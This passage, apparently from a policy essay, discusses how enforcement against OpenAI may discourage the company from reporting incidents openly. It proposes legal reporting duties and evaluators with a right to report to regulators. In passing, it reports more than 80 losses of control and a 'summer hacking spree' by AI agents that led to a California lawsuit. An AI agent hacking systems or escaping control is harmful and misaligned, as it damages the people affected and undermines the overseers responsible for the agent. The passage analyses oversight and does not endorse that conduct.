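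Enforcement can discourage the openness it depends on. The figure of more than 80 losses of control came from OpenAI itself. If every admission can reappear in a complaint, the company's lawyers may advise its engineers to write less down. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that Bonta already accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations, while the company says it has cooperated. A legal duty to report incidents helps because silence then becomes a violation too. Embedded evaluators could also help if they had a legal right to report their findings to a regulator, but for now they work inside AI companies only with the companies' permission.
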